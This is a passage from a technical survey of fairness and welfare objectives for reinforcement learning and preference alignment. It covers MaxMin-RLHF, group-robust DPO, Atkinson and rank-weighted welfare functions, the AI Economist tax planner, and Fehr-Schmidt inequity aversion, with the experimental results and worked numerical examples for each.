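4. Estimate every group's expected reward under the current policy and find the lowest.
5. Update the policy with PPO to raise that group's reward, minus the KL penalty, and go back to step 4.

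The last two steps work like GGF-PPO in the previous section, and the objective is again ex ante. It also assumes that annotators choose honestly and that scores from separately fitted reward models are comparable. Both assumptions can fail.

Once the groups are fixed, the objective ignores their size, so a group of ten people counts as much as a group of ten thousand. The number of groups the designer chooses therefore matters a great deal. If there are too few, a small minority may be placed in a larger group and have its preferences averaged away again, while if there are too many, a handful of eccentric annotators could determine the policy.

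### What the experiments found

The first test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Eighty per cent of the preference data favoured positive sentiment and 20 per cent favoured brevity. With one pooled reward, the model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. With MaxMin-RLHF, the reviews were both positive and short. Since a review can easily be both, the test shows that a pooled reward can neglect a minority even when satisfying it would barely affect the majority, but not what happens when the groups' wishes conflict.

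In the second test, the groups did have conflicting preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of simulated groups. In one pair, one group wanted answers that an elementary school student could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. Another pair disagreed about whether answers should be concise or very informative, and the last about whether they should be friendly or unfriendly. GPT-4 made each simulated user's choices, following a one-sentence instruction for that user's group.

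For the first pair, they trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two groups' preferences and measured how often it ranked answers as each group would.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy had already occurred at 2:1, where its accuracy had fallen by 0.216 while the majority's had risen by only 0.06. At 10:1, the reward model's accuracy on the minority's pairs was below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so training on that model would push the policy away from what the minority wanted.

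Expectation-maximisation sorted every user into the right group after four rounds. The researchers then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won when judged by each group's standard. In the 10:1 column, the second group of each pair is the minority.

| Group's preference | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward, 1:1 | One reward, 10:1 |
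|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school level | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| PhD level | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Concise | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Informative | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Friendly | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Unfriendly | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the 10:1 policies without lowering the majority's. However, Chakraborty and colleagues describe sorting users who were evenly divided between the two groups, so the 1:1 column is the closer comparison. In that column, the second group's gains range from 2 to 8 points.

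These differences are small for a test with 50 prompts, where a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. All six comparisons with the 1:1 policies point in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring. A bigger worry is that GPT-4 was both the annotator and the judge, and that each simulated user followed one clear instruction. Real people hold mixtures of preferences that vary by topic, so sorting them into groups should be much harder.

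### Training without a reward model

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly, making the answers people chose more likely relative to the ones they rejected. Its loss is high when the model fits people's choices badly. Ramesh and colleagues compute this loss separately for each group and minimise the largest.

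They do so through the game between agent and adversary from the previous section, multiplying each group's weight by an exponential of its latest loss. Correcting for group size keeps a small group from falling behind just because its examples come up less often. The method provably converges when the loss is convex, as it is when fine-tuning only the last layer of a language model.

Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, this method requires knowing each person's group, which it adds to the prompt. The model can therefore give different groups different answers, so they no longer compete over a single one. The groups can still differ in how well the model learns their preferences. This fits Ramesh and colleagues' finding that their method has no significant advantage over ordinary training when groups have equal amounts of data and their preferences are about equally hard to learn.

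The experiment used Gemma-2B and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each country's most popular answer was treated as preferred and a random alternative as rejected. Over five runs, the method lowered the loss for the country where the model performed worst, raised accuracy there, and narrowed the gap between the best and worst countries. It increased the weight of only the two countries where the model had been least accurate at the start.

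But a group can have a high loss without being badly served, because no model can predict people's choices well when they disagree among themselves. Such a group keeps receiving extra weight even when more training can do little for it. Ramesh and colleagues also warn that the worst-case objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they offer a parameter that trades worst-case performance off against the average.

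### Projecting onto a target and mixing trained policies

MaxMin-RLHF needs a new round of reinforcement learning whenever the designer changes the welfare function. Two methods from 2025 avoid this by training one policy for each reward and then combining the policies. In their experiments each reward measures a quality of an answer, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, but the mathematics is the same when each reward represents a group of people.

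Both rely on a property of the KL penalty. If πₖ is the best policy for reward k, then the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights wₖ that add up to 1, is proportional to

π₁^w₁ × π₂^w₂ × … × πₙ^wₙ

A developer can compute this product while the models generate text, so only the weights remain to be found.

*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) uses the welfare function (Σ αᵢ rᵢᵖ)^(1/p), where αᵢ is the importance of reward rᵢ. With equal αᵢ, it ranks options exactly as the prioritarian family does with ρ = 1 − p, so it approaches maximin as p falls towards minus infinity. The designer picks a target welfare level c, and the algorithm looks for the list of rewards nearest to the current one whose welfare reaches c. The direction from the current list to that one determines the next weights. For maximin, the nearest list is the current one with every reward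 below c raised to c, so each reward's weight is proportional to its shortfall from c. If c is 1.5 and the rewards are 1.1 and 1.3, the shortfalls are 0.4 and 0.2, so the weights are two thirds and one third.

The designer has to guess c. Xiong and Singh proved that the resulting minimum falls below the best possible one by at most (√m + 1) times the error in the guess, where m is the number of rewards. Their method had mixed results against MaxMin-RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter model. Its minimum was higher for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135) but lower for harmlessness and humour (1.097 against 1.146), although both methods were meant to maximise the minimum.

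Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, look for the weights directly. They first subtract from each reward the highest score, after the KL penalty, that any policy could achieve on it. The "worst-off" party is then the one furthest below what a policy of its own would give it, which may not be the one with the lowest reward. The policy minimises this largest alignment gap. In the 80/20 example, the two groups' own policies mirror each other, so the method gives the groups equal weights and the combined policy offers A and B equally often, whatever the size of each group.

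Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5-7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare its answers with the reference model's. They also tested Reward Soups, which combines the three trained models with equal weights. The table shows each method's lowest win rate across the three qualities.

| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 |
| Reward Soups | 44.8 | 50.0 |
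| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 46.1 |

MPO had the highest minimum in both cases, although at β = 0.1 all three methods left the model less helpful than the reference model. Surprisingly, equal weights beat MaxMin-RLHF both times, even though equal weighting doesn't involve identifying the worst-off quality. At β = 0.1 they also gave a higher average than MPO, 53.5 against 51.2. MPO takes little compute to train because it avoids reinforcement learning, but it has to keep several models in memory to produce each answer.

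### Softer minimums and separate answers in 2026

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, tested whether optimizing only for the worst-off group is a good way to help it. They trained three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on two opinion survey datasets, one grouped by country and the other by American demographic group. A separate predictor estimated how each group would answer, and the model's reward for each group depended on how well it matched the predictions. They combined the groups' rewards by taking the average, by taking the minimum, or by their own method, APPA.

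APPA keeps a running average of each group's past scores and gives more weight to groups with lower averages, but never gives any group zero weight. If two groups average 0.4 and 0.5, for example, their weights are about 73 and 27 per cent. When the groups' scores are nearly equal, APPA switches to a plain average. The table shows how well Llama-3.2-3B ranked survey answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

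| Rule | Worst country | Mean of countries | Worst US group | Mean of US groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.417 | 0.526 | 0.270 | 0.475 |
| Minimum | 0.431 | 0.451 | 0.294 | 0.434 |
| APPA | 0.487 | 0.536 | 0.285 | 0.499 |

For countries, APPA did better for the worst-off than the minimum and had the highest mean. For the American groups, the minimum did slightly better for the worst-off, but its mean was 0.065 lower. On another task, where the models predicted the share of people choosing each answer, the minimum sometimes did slightly worse than the plain average even for the worst-off group.

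One reason may be that training on a single group's reward throws away what the model could learn from the others. Another may be a mismatch between training and testing: Srewa and colleagues combine the groups' rewards separately for each answer in training, but in testing they identify the worst-off group by its average over all questions. The previous section described this difference between the expected minimum and the smallest expected return.

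*TriAlign* (2026) softens the minimum in another way. It adds Nash welfare, the sum of the logarithms of the groups' returns, to the usual average, which gives a group with a low return more weight but never all of it.

Brodkey and colleagues question whether the groups need to share a policy. A chatbot that knows something about its users can answer them differently, as in the work of Ramesh and colleagues. This is simple if each person belongs to one group, but someone who is young, rural and religious belongs to three and can still receive only one answer. Their algorithm, GLHF, learns from one comparison per person and gives a guarantee to every group at once, even when groups overlap. It compares each group's welfare with the most that group could get from any fixed set of probabilities over the candidate answers. Distortion is that maximum divided by the group's welfare, so a distortion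 of 1 means that the group gets the maximum.

With enough data, no group's distortion exceeds

(b/2) × (eᵇ + 1)/(eᵇ − 1)

where b measures how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. At b = 1 the limit is 1.08, so every group gets at least 92 per cent of its benchmark. At b = 5 it is 2.53, or 39 per cent. The guarantee gets weaker as people become more reliable because their choices then reveal which answer they prefer but little about how strongly.

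In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a single policy that no alternative would beat in comparisons across the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues regard their guarantee as stronger than a maximin one, since maximin protects only the worst-off group. But GLHF can be used only if the groups that matter and their members are known in advance. It also requires more data to protect smaller groups. For the same bound on error, a group that makes up 1 per cent of users requires about ten times as much data in total as one that makes up 10 per cent.

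## Prioritarian weights: counting gains to the worse-off for more

APPA and TriAlign softened the minimum by giving every group some weight and giving worse-off groups more. A prioritarian objective does the same through an explicit formula, so the designer can calculate how much a gain to one party counts relative to the same gain to another.

### The Atkinson family

The family of functions given in the first section, f(u) = u^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), or log u at ρ = 1, takes its name from the economist Anthony Atkinson, who used it to measure income inequality. Its derivative gives the weight on a small gain:

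f′(u) = u^(−ρ)

At ρ = 0 everyone's weight is 1. Otherwise, a party at 1 has 20^ρ times the weight of a party at 20. That is about 4.5 times at ρ = 0.5, 20 times at ρ = 1 and 400 times at ρ = 2.

A party's weight falls as it gains, so a large change has to be scored with f itself. If party 1 rises from 1 to 4 at ρ = 2, multiplying its gain by its starting weight of 1 gives an improvement of 3, but f(u) = −1/u rises by only 0.75, from −1 to −0.25.

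The next table applies the formula to the three policies from the first section: A = (1, 20, 20), B = (6, 7, 7) and C = (4, 14, 14). Raw scores are hard to compare across values of ρ, so each entry is the utility level that would produce the same score if all three parties had it.

| ρ | A | B | C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.67 | 6.67 | 10.67 | A |
| 0.5 | 10.99 | 6.66 | 9.99 | A |
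| 1 | 7.37 | 6.65 | 9.22 | C |
| 2 | 2.73 | 6.63 | 7.64 | C |
| 3 | 1.73 | 6.61 | 6.42 | B |

The best policy changes from A to C at a ρ of about 0.68, and from C to B at about 2.81. As ρ grows, each policy's column approaches its lowest utility. B's column hardly changes because its parties are already nearly equal. The designer has to choose ρ, and the section on total welfare covers the evidence on which values people favour.

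When ρ is 1 or more, f(u) falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so no gain to anyone else can make up for leaving one party at zero. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* describes leximin's preference for (1, 1, …, 1) over (0, 100, …, 100) as debatable, and every Atkinson function with ρ of 1 or more shares that preference. At ρ = 0.5, by contrast, (0, 100, 100) scores 40 and (1, 1, 1) scores 6. For any positive ρ, the weight u^(−ρ) grows without limit as u approaches zero, which can make gradients explode in training.

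### Weights that depend on rank

Generalised Gini functions give priority in another way. They sort the utilities from lowest to highest and multiply each by a weight for its position:

G(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

Here u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility, u₍₂₎ the second-lowest, and so on. The weights usually add up to 1. Here is how three sets of weights score the same policies:

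| Weights | A | B | C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 8.6 | 6.4 | 8.0 | A |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 6.7 | 6.3 | 7.0 | C |
| (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) | 4.8 | 6.2 | 6.0 | B |

Parties 2 and 3 are tied in every policy, so only w₁ affects the result. A is best when w₁ is below two thirds, and B is best when w₁ is above seven ninths.

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, list the limiting cases: equal weights give the average, putting all the weight on the lowest position gives maximin, and making each weight vastly larger than the next gives leximin. They also point out that G(u) is the lowest score obtainable by assigning the same weights to the parties in any order. G(u) is therefore the score under an adversary like the maximin one described earlier, except that this adversary can only decide which party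 gets which weight.

Rank weights do not depend on the size of the gaps between parties. With weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a small gain to the worst-off party counts twice as much as the same gain to the next party up, whether the two are nearly equal or at 1 and 20. In the Atkinson family, the worst-off party's gain would count only slightly more in the first case but much more in the second.

### Unaffected parties and the zero point

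Suppose parties 1 and 2 get (4, 12) under one option and (6, 7) under another, while party 3 gets the same under both. With rank weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), from worst-off to best-off, the first option wins by 8.0 to 7.7 if party 3 is at 20, but the second wins by 3.1 to 3.0 if party 3 is at 1. When party 3 is the worst-off, the other two each move up a rank, which changes the ratio between their weights from 2 to 3.

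This violates separability, which requires that the ranking of two options not depend on the levels of parties that neither option affects. *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* discusses separability as one of the standard axioms, along with Pareto, anonymity, Pigou-Dalton and continuity. The Atkinson form satisfies separability because party 3 adds the same f(u₃) to both totals. Whatever party 3's level, the first option ranks higher at ρ = 1 and the second ranks higher at ρ = 2.

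Separability matters because it lets a designer leave everyone the agent cannot affect out of the calculation. With rank weights, an agent choosing between two patients may need to know how a third person in another city is doing. This dependence on other people's levels also makes rank weights less like Parfit's Priority View and more like the view that inequality is bad in itself. With three parties, the sum of utilities minus λ times the gaps between pairs is itself a rank-weighted sum, with weights 1 + 2λ, 1 and 1 − 2λ from worst-off to best-off. It counts as a generalised Gini function for any λ between 0 and ½. Above ½, the last weight is negative, so the agent's objective rises when it harms a party who is alone at the top.

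The Atkinson form has a different weakness because it depends on where zero is. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, note that it requires a ratio scale for well-being, meaning one with a true zero, like length or weight. Adding 10 to every utility in the three policies changes the best one at ρ = 1 from C to A. The best policy under rank weights stays the same, because every policy's score rises by 10. In reinforcement learning the zero is often arbitrary. Giving every party a bonus of one unit per step to help the agent learn would weaken the priority that an Atkinson objective gives the worst-off.

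A theorem in welfare economics shows that, under a few standard conditions, the plain sum and leximin are the only separable objectives that require neither a true zero nor a fixed unit.

### Weights recomputed from current returns

To train an agent on a prioritarian objective, an algorithm needs to know which way to adjust the policy. Let Jᵢ be party i's expected return. By the chain rule, the gradient of the objective is

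Σ f′(Jᵢ) ∇Jᵢ

where ∇Jᵢ is the direction of change that raises party i's return fastest. Each update is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning step on a weighted sum of rewards. With an Atkinson objective the weights are Jᵢ^(−ρ). The algorithm estimates the returns, computes the weights, takes a step and starts again. A party that catches up loses weight, and one that falls behind gains it.

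Siddique, Weng and Zimmer do this with rank weights. Their agent has a second network, the critic, which predicts a separate return for each party. The algorithm averages these predictions over stored starting states, sorts the parties, and gives the largest weight to the party with the lowest predicted return. Applying this to PPO and A2C gives GGF-PPO and GGF-A2C. The maximin experiments described earlier used GGF-PPO with all the weight on the lowest return. GGF-DQN instead picks the action whose predicted returns have the highest rank-weighted sum, so its objective is ex post.

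The tests used weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, from the worst-off party to the best-off. How much priority this gives the worst-off depends on the number of parties. With two species, the worse-off one has twice the weight of the other. With 16 computers sharing a network, the worst-off has 32,768 times the weight of the best-off and about half the total weight, so the objective is much closer to maximin.

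In the sea otter simulation described earlier, the standard algorithms reached a higher total density of animals, but all three rank-weighted versions had a higher density of the scarcer species and less inequality between the two. At a junction with four roads, the rank-weighted versions had somewhat longer average waits but spread them more evenly, and GGF-PPO scored best on the welfare function. The rank-weighted algorithms also shared bandwidth more equally among the 16 computers.

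*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* reports an earlier traffic test with eight lanes. Over 20 runs, the average wait was 427.05 time steps with rank weights and 420.72 with ordinary DQN. Rank weights therefore made the average wait about 1.5 per cent longer in exchange for a fairer spread of waits. This increase is small, but traffic lights can often help one lane without delaying the others much.

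### The AI Economist's inverse-income weights

A designer can also write the weights into the reward by a fixed formula. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, simulated an economy where agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn coins. A planner, also trained by reinforcement learning, sets tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years. The revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. One of the planner's objectives is

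Σ ωᵢuᵢ, with ωᵢ proportional to 1/Cᵢ and all the weights adding up to 1

where Cᵢ is the number of coins agent i holds. An earlier paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), lists this beside two other choices: a weight of 1 for everyone, and a weight of 1 for the poorest agent and 0 for the rest.

The inverse-income objective, which Zheng and colleagues call utilitarian, gives priority to poorer agents in two ways. Each extra coin adds less utility as an agent gets richer, so an agent with a tenth of another's coins gains about 1.7 times as much utility from one more coin. The inverse-income weight multiplies that ratio by ten.

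The formula's score can fall when one agent gains and nobody loses, because the weights change with the outcome the planner is trying to improve. Take two agents with 10 and 1,000 coins, and ignore the cost of their labour. Their utilities are 6.3 and 263.9, and the weighted average is 8.90. If the richer agent's holdings double to 2,000, its utility rises to 450.9, but its weight roughly halves and the score falls to 8.56. A planner could therefore raise the score by making the rich poorer, even if no one else benefited. This cannot happen with an Atkinson objective, since f always increases. Nor can it happen with a weighted sum if the algorithm treats the weights as constants during each update, as in the gradient method above.

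The planner's other objective is the product of equality and productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is 1 minus a rescaled Gini index. For N agents, the product equals the total number of coins minus 1/(N − 1) times the sum of the gaps between pairs of agents. It is therefore a sum of the agents' coins weighted by rank. With four agents, the weights from poorest to richest are proportional to 3, 2, 1 and 0, so giving the richest agent another coin does not raise the objective.

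Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes with those from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which is optimal in a simple economy where everyone makes a single decision. In such an economy, the planner learned nearly the same taxes as the formula produces. In the richer simulation, the planner did better than the formula on both objectives.

| Objective | Gain over the Saez tax, 4 agents | Gain over the Saez tax, 10 agents |
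|---|---|---|
| Inverse-income weights | over 8% | 2% |
| Equality × productivity | over 12% | 8.6% |

With four agents and inverse-income weights, the planner set its highest tax rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets just below and above that range. Transfers from the most skilled agent to the others were 46 per cent larger than under the other tax systems. Agents with high incomes learned to reduce their tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others, and the planner's gains already account for this.

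The ranking of the simpler taxes depended on the objective. The Saez tax always beat a version of the US federal income tax under inverse-income weights, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the results as a whole also depend on the objective, and that they rest on the assumption that people can respond only through the actions in the simulation. Real taxpayers can also emigrate or hide income.

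### Functions for returns below zero

The Atkinson form is undefined for negative utilities unless ρ is 0, and returns in reinforcement learning are often negative, as in the traffic tasks above. One alternative is the exponential function f(u) = −exp(−u), which is defined for any utility and gives a small gain to a party at utility u a weight of exp(−u). A party's weight is multiplied by about 2.7 for each unit its utility falls. The smoothed minimum in ERAM, covered earlier, has this form.

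The exponential is separable, and adding the same amount to everyone's utility does not change its ranking of options. But the ranking does depend on the unit of utility. With the original utilities, B ranks first among the three policies. Dividing all utilities by 10 puts C first, and dividing them by 20 instead puts A first. The unit therefore affects how much priority the worse-off get, as ρ does in the Atkinson family, and a designer who rescales rewards to make training smoother may change that priority without noticing.

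Another problem is that the weight all but vanishes for anyone doing well. Soft maximin functions keep the steep priority for parties below zero but treat gains above it more generously. One of them joins two curves at zero:

f(u) = log(u + 1) for u > 0, and f(u) = 1 − exp(−u) for u ≤ 0

Another function adds the term u to the exponential, giving f(u) = u + 1 − exp(−u). The table shows the weight each function puts on a small gain.

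| Party's utility | Exponential | Exponential below zero, logarithm above | Exponential plus straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 21.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Under the plain exponential, even an enormous gain to a party at 20 cannot justify a noticeable loss to a party at 0, but under the joined function a large enough gain can. The third function is close to the plain sum once everyone is well above zero, so it gives priority mainly to people near or below zero. But the second and third functions depend on both the zero and the unit. The designer has to decide what level of welfare counts as zero, because priority rises steeply below it.

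### The average of the worst-off fraction

With a large population, a designer may want to protect more than the single worst-off person without choosing a weight for every rank. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (Fan, Qi and Xu, 2026) maximises the average outcome of the worst-off fraction α of the population. At α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it approaches the minimum. In finance, the same formula is called expected shortfall and measures the risk of large losses.

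Their problem is a single decision rather than a sequence: who should get a treatment, such as a medicine or a training course, given what is known about each person. They give the example of a drug that helps most people at risk of diabetes but harms the minority at highest risk. Maximising the average could mean prescribing it to nearly everyone. The α-version needs no list of disadvantaged groups, since it looks only at outcomes. But the people in the bottom fraction change with the policy, so the method has to find the cut-off as it goes. It does so by choosing the policy and a number η together to maximise

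η + (1/α) × the average of min(Y − η, 0)

where Y is a person's outcome. The second term penalises shortfalls below η, and the best η is the cut-off for the bottom fraction.

When people are ranked from worst-off to best-off, everyone below the cut-off has the same weight, 1/α, and everyone above it has none. Fan and colleagues show that the objective therefore fails the Pigou-Dalton principle. It rewards a transfer from someone above the cut-off to someone below, but not a transfer between two people on the same side. For example, with three parties and α = ⅔, (1, 9, 20) and (4, 6, 20) both score 5, although the second distribution results from moving 3 units from the middle party to the worst-off. Averaging the objective over every value of α fixes this. If the values of α are weighted suitably, the average is the standard Gini welfare function, in which each person's weight declines steadily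 with rank.

Fan and colleagues applied their method to data from a US job-training experiment. Policies aimed at the bottom 25 or 30 per cent of outcomes also performed well when judged by a range of other values of α. Policies aimed at the bottom 80 per cent, or at the average, could leave the bottom quarter substantially worse off. In a simulation based on the same data, aiming at the bottom quarter raised the lower outcomes and reduced the higher ones. Using Gini weights had the same effects, but they were much weaker.

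### Deciding whose feedback to collect

Developers can also give priority to the worse-off before training starts, when they decide whose opinions to pay for. Human judgments are expensive, so developers often have a language model guess which answer a person would prefer. The guesses are less accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a prioritarian objective to decide which guesses to replace with real answers, a method they call WAPA.

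Each person's utility Uᵢ is 1 minus the average squared error in the guesses about them, and a real answer has no error. In the notation used here, the value of asking person i about one comparison is approximately proportional to

expected error × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + 0.5)^(−ρ)

The weight wᵢ lets developers favour a target group, and the last factor gives more weight to people whom the model currently predicts badly. To estimate the error without knowing the answer, WAPA compares the model's prediction with the average prediction of three other models. It then asks the most valuable question, updates that person's utility and repeats. Ding and colleagues proved that this one-at-a-time rule finds the best set of questions for the estimated objective.

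They tested it on simulated people with written profiles. The budget covered 20 per cent of comparisons, and the target group was a randomly chosen tenth of the people. The table shows average utility, in per cent, for the profiles from Africa.

| Method | Everyone | Worst-predicted tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 81.87 | 77.05 | 80.96 |
| Random questions | 85.53 | 81.81 | 84.87 |
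| WAPA, ρ = 0, equal weights | 90.38 | 87.53 | 90.39 |
| WAPA, ρ = 6, double weight for target group | 90.24 | 87.11 | 94.43 |

WAPA helped the worst-predicted tenth a great deal, but almost none of that gain came from the priority parameter, ρ. With equal weights, raising ρ from 0 to 6 added only 0.08 to 0.29 points for that tenth across four collections of profiles. Doubling the target group's weight at ρ = 0 added 9 to 10 points for that group.

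The formula shows why such a high ρ had so little effect. Before any questions, the average was 0.77 for the worst-predicted tenth and 0.82 for everyone. Adding 0.5 raises these to 1.27 and 1.32, and even at ρ = 6 the lower figure gets only about 25 per cent more weight than the higher. A seemingly extreme ρ can therefore have a mild effect when utilities are close together or far from zero. Raising ρ had more effect once the target group had double weight. An increase to 6 then recovered 1.16 to 1.54 points for the worst-predicted tenth, though the target group did somewhat worse.

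The differences shrank further in the models trained on this data. Across four combinations of ρ and target weight, average utility for people seen in training, utility for the worst-predicted tenth and utility for the target group each varied by at most 0.13 points. WAPA beat random questions by at least 0.37 points. For these models, finding the wrong guesses mattered more than whom the objective favoured. WAPA's "worst-off" are the people whose preferences the model predicts worst, and they may not be badly off in any other way.

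## Inequity aversion as a term in an agent's reward

The objectives in the previous sections combine everybody's welfare into one goal. Inequity aversion usually starts from a single agent's own reward and subtracts a penalty when other agents have more or less than it does. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the standard formula in 1999 as a model of human behaviour. They wanted to explain, for example, why people in laboratory games share money they could keep.

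### The Fehr-Schmidt utility

If N agents receive rewards r₁ to r_N, agent i's subjective utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over the other agents j. The weight α sets the penalty for having less than others, and β sets the penalty for having more. (They are unrelated to the α and β of earlier sections.) The two penalties are often called envy and guilt, which is convenient shorthand and implies nothing about what a program feels. Fehr and Schmidt thought that α is larger than β for most people, though the evidence is mixed.

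Suppose two agents have rewards of 4 and 10, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The poorer agent's utility is 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1, and the richer agent's is 10 − 0.25 × 6 = 8.5. The table shows how three changes would affect them.

| Change | Rewards | Poorer agent's utility | Richer agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 10) | 1 | 8.5 |
| The richer agent loses its surplus | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| The richer agent hands over one unit | (5, 9) | 3 | 8 |
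| The poorer agent gains one unit at no cost to the other | (5, 10) | 2.5 | 8.75 |

Destroying the surplus raises the poorer agent's utility from 1 to 4, although its reward stays at 4. The agent would gain even if it gave up 2 of its 4 units to bring the other agent down to its level. When destruction is free, any positive α makes it worthwhile. The designer's objective in the first section, the sum of utilities minus λ times the gaps, favoured levelling down only when λ was above 1.

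Handing over a unit lowers the richer agent's utility from 8.5 to 8. The agent loses 1 unit, but the gap narrows by 2, which reduces its inequity penalty by 2β, so it gains only if β exceeds 0.5. For the richest of five agents, β must exceed 0.8. With a smaller β, an agent can still gain by helping if the recipient receives more than the giver loses. At β = 0.25, the richer of two agents gains by giving up one unit if the other receives more than three.

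### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

The formula assumes that everyone receives one reward at the same moment. In a longer game, an agent that eats an apple now would seem to be ahead for one step and level again at the next. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, solved this by giving each agent j a smoothed reward:

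eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

The smoothed reward is a running total in which old rewards fade at a rate set by the discount factor γ and a number λ between 0 and 1. At every step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus the two penalties. Hughes and colleagues let each agent observe everyone's smoothed reward so that the penalties can be calculated from them.

They tested it on groups of five agents in two games where each apple gives a reward of 1. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river and stops apples from growing in a nearby field. An agent has to leave the field to clean the river, and gets no reward for cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby and never grow back where none are left, so agents that eat quickly ruin the supply for everyone. In both games, agents can fine each other, which takes 1 from the sender's reward and 50 from the target's.

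The two penalties helped in different games.

| Penalty | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| For having more (β) | Large gain in total reward when all five agents had it | Small gain when all five had it |
| For having less (α) | No gain | Large gain, even when only one agent in five had it |

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, which makes apples grow for the others. In the successful groups, two of the five agents regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. Fines did not help because they do not make cleaning more rewarding.

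In Harvest, by contrast, an envious agent fines those who are ahead, who are often the ones overharvesting. The others then learn to eat more slowly. But each fine removes 51 units from the total reward, the value of 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues describe this way of getting cooperation as grossly inefficient. Of all the weights they tried, α = 5 and β = 0.05 gave the strongest results.

A simple model shows why guilt works only when many agents have it. Suppose that, in the short run, cooperators each receive c and free-riders each receive a larger amount d. If x of the N agents in a large group cooperate, a free-rider's guilt penalty is β(d − c)x/N. This penalty is close to zero when almost nobody cooperates, because few agents are then poorer than the free-rider. Agents without the penalty can also exploit those that have it.

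### What delaying the penalties did

Hughes and colleagues argue that the penalties help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later reward. Overharvesting brings an immediate reward, but the shortage it causes comes much later, so a learning agent may never connect the two. A penalty for being ahead, or a fine from an envious agent, arrives soon after the harmful act.

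They tested this by delivering the penalties late. Delayed guilt penalties no longer improved the total reward in Cleanup. In Harvest, envious agents policed the others effectively only when their penalty coincided with the overharvesting. If the penalties worked only by changing how much each outcome was worth overall, a delay should have mattered much less. The results support the credit-assignment account, but they also suggest that some of the benefit had little to do with fairness, since any well-timed signal against overharvesting might have helped.

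### Whom the two penalties serve

Neither penalty specifically targets the worst-off. An agent can reduce its envy penalty by raising its own reward or lowering that of a better-off agent. If the agent is itself the worst-off, raising its own reward helps, but its envy penalty gives other agents no reason to help it. If it is in the middle, its envy penalty doesn't depend on the rewards of the agents below it.

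The guilt penalty gives an agent a reason to help others, but not to help the worst-off first. Suppose an agent has 20 and two others have 1 and 15. Giving one unit to either of them reduces the penalty by the same amount, 3β/2. A prioritarian objective would favour the agent with 1, and a maximin objective would count only that agent. The guilt penalty also disappears once the helper is no longer ahead of the others, however badly off they are.

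Hughes and colleagues showed the effects of both penalties in three small games played by pairs of agents. The agents were in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button. In one game, the agent with twice as many apples could add apples to the other's room without reducing its own reward. In another, one agent had all the apples and could send the uneaten ones to the other. Ordinary agents learned not to press the button in either game, but guilty agents pressed it significantly more often, even when pressing it could only reduce their own reward.

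In the third game, the agent with fewer apples could remove the other's uneaten apples without getting any of them. Envious agents learned to do this, which is a form of levelling down. Neither a maximin nor a prioritarian objective rewards levelling down, as the first section explained.

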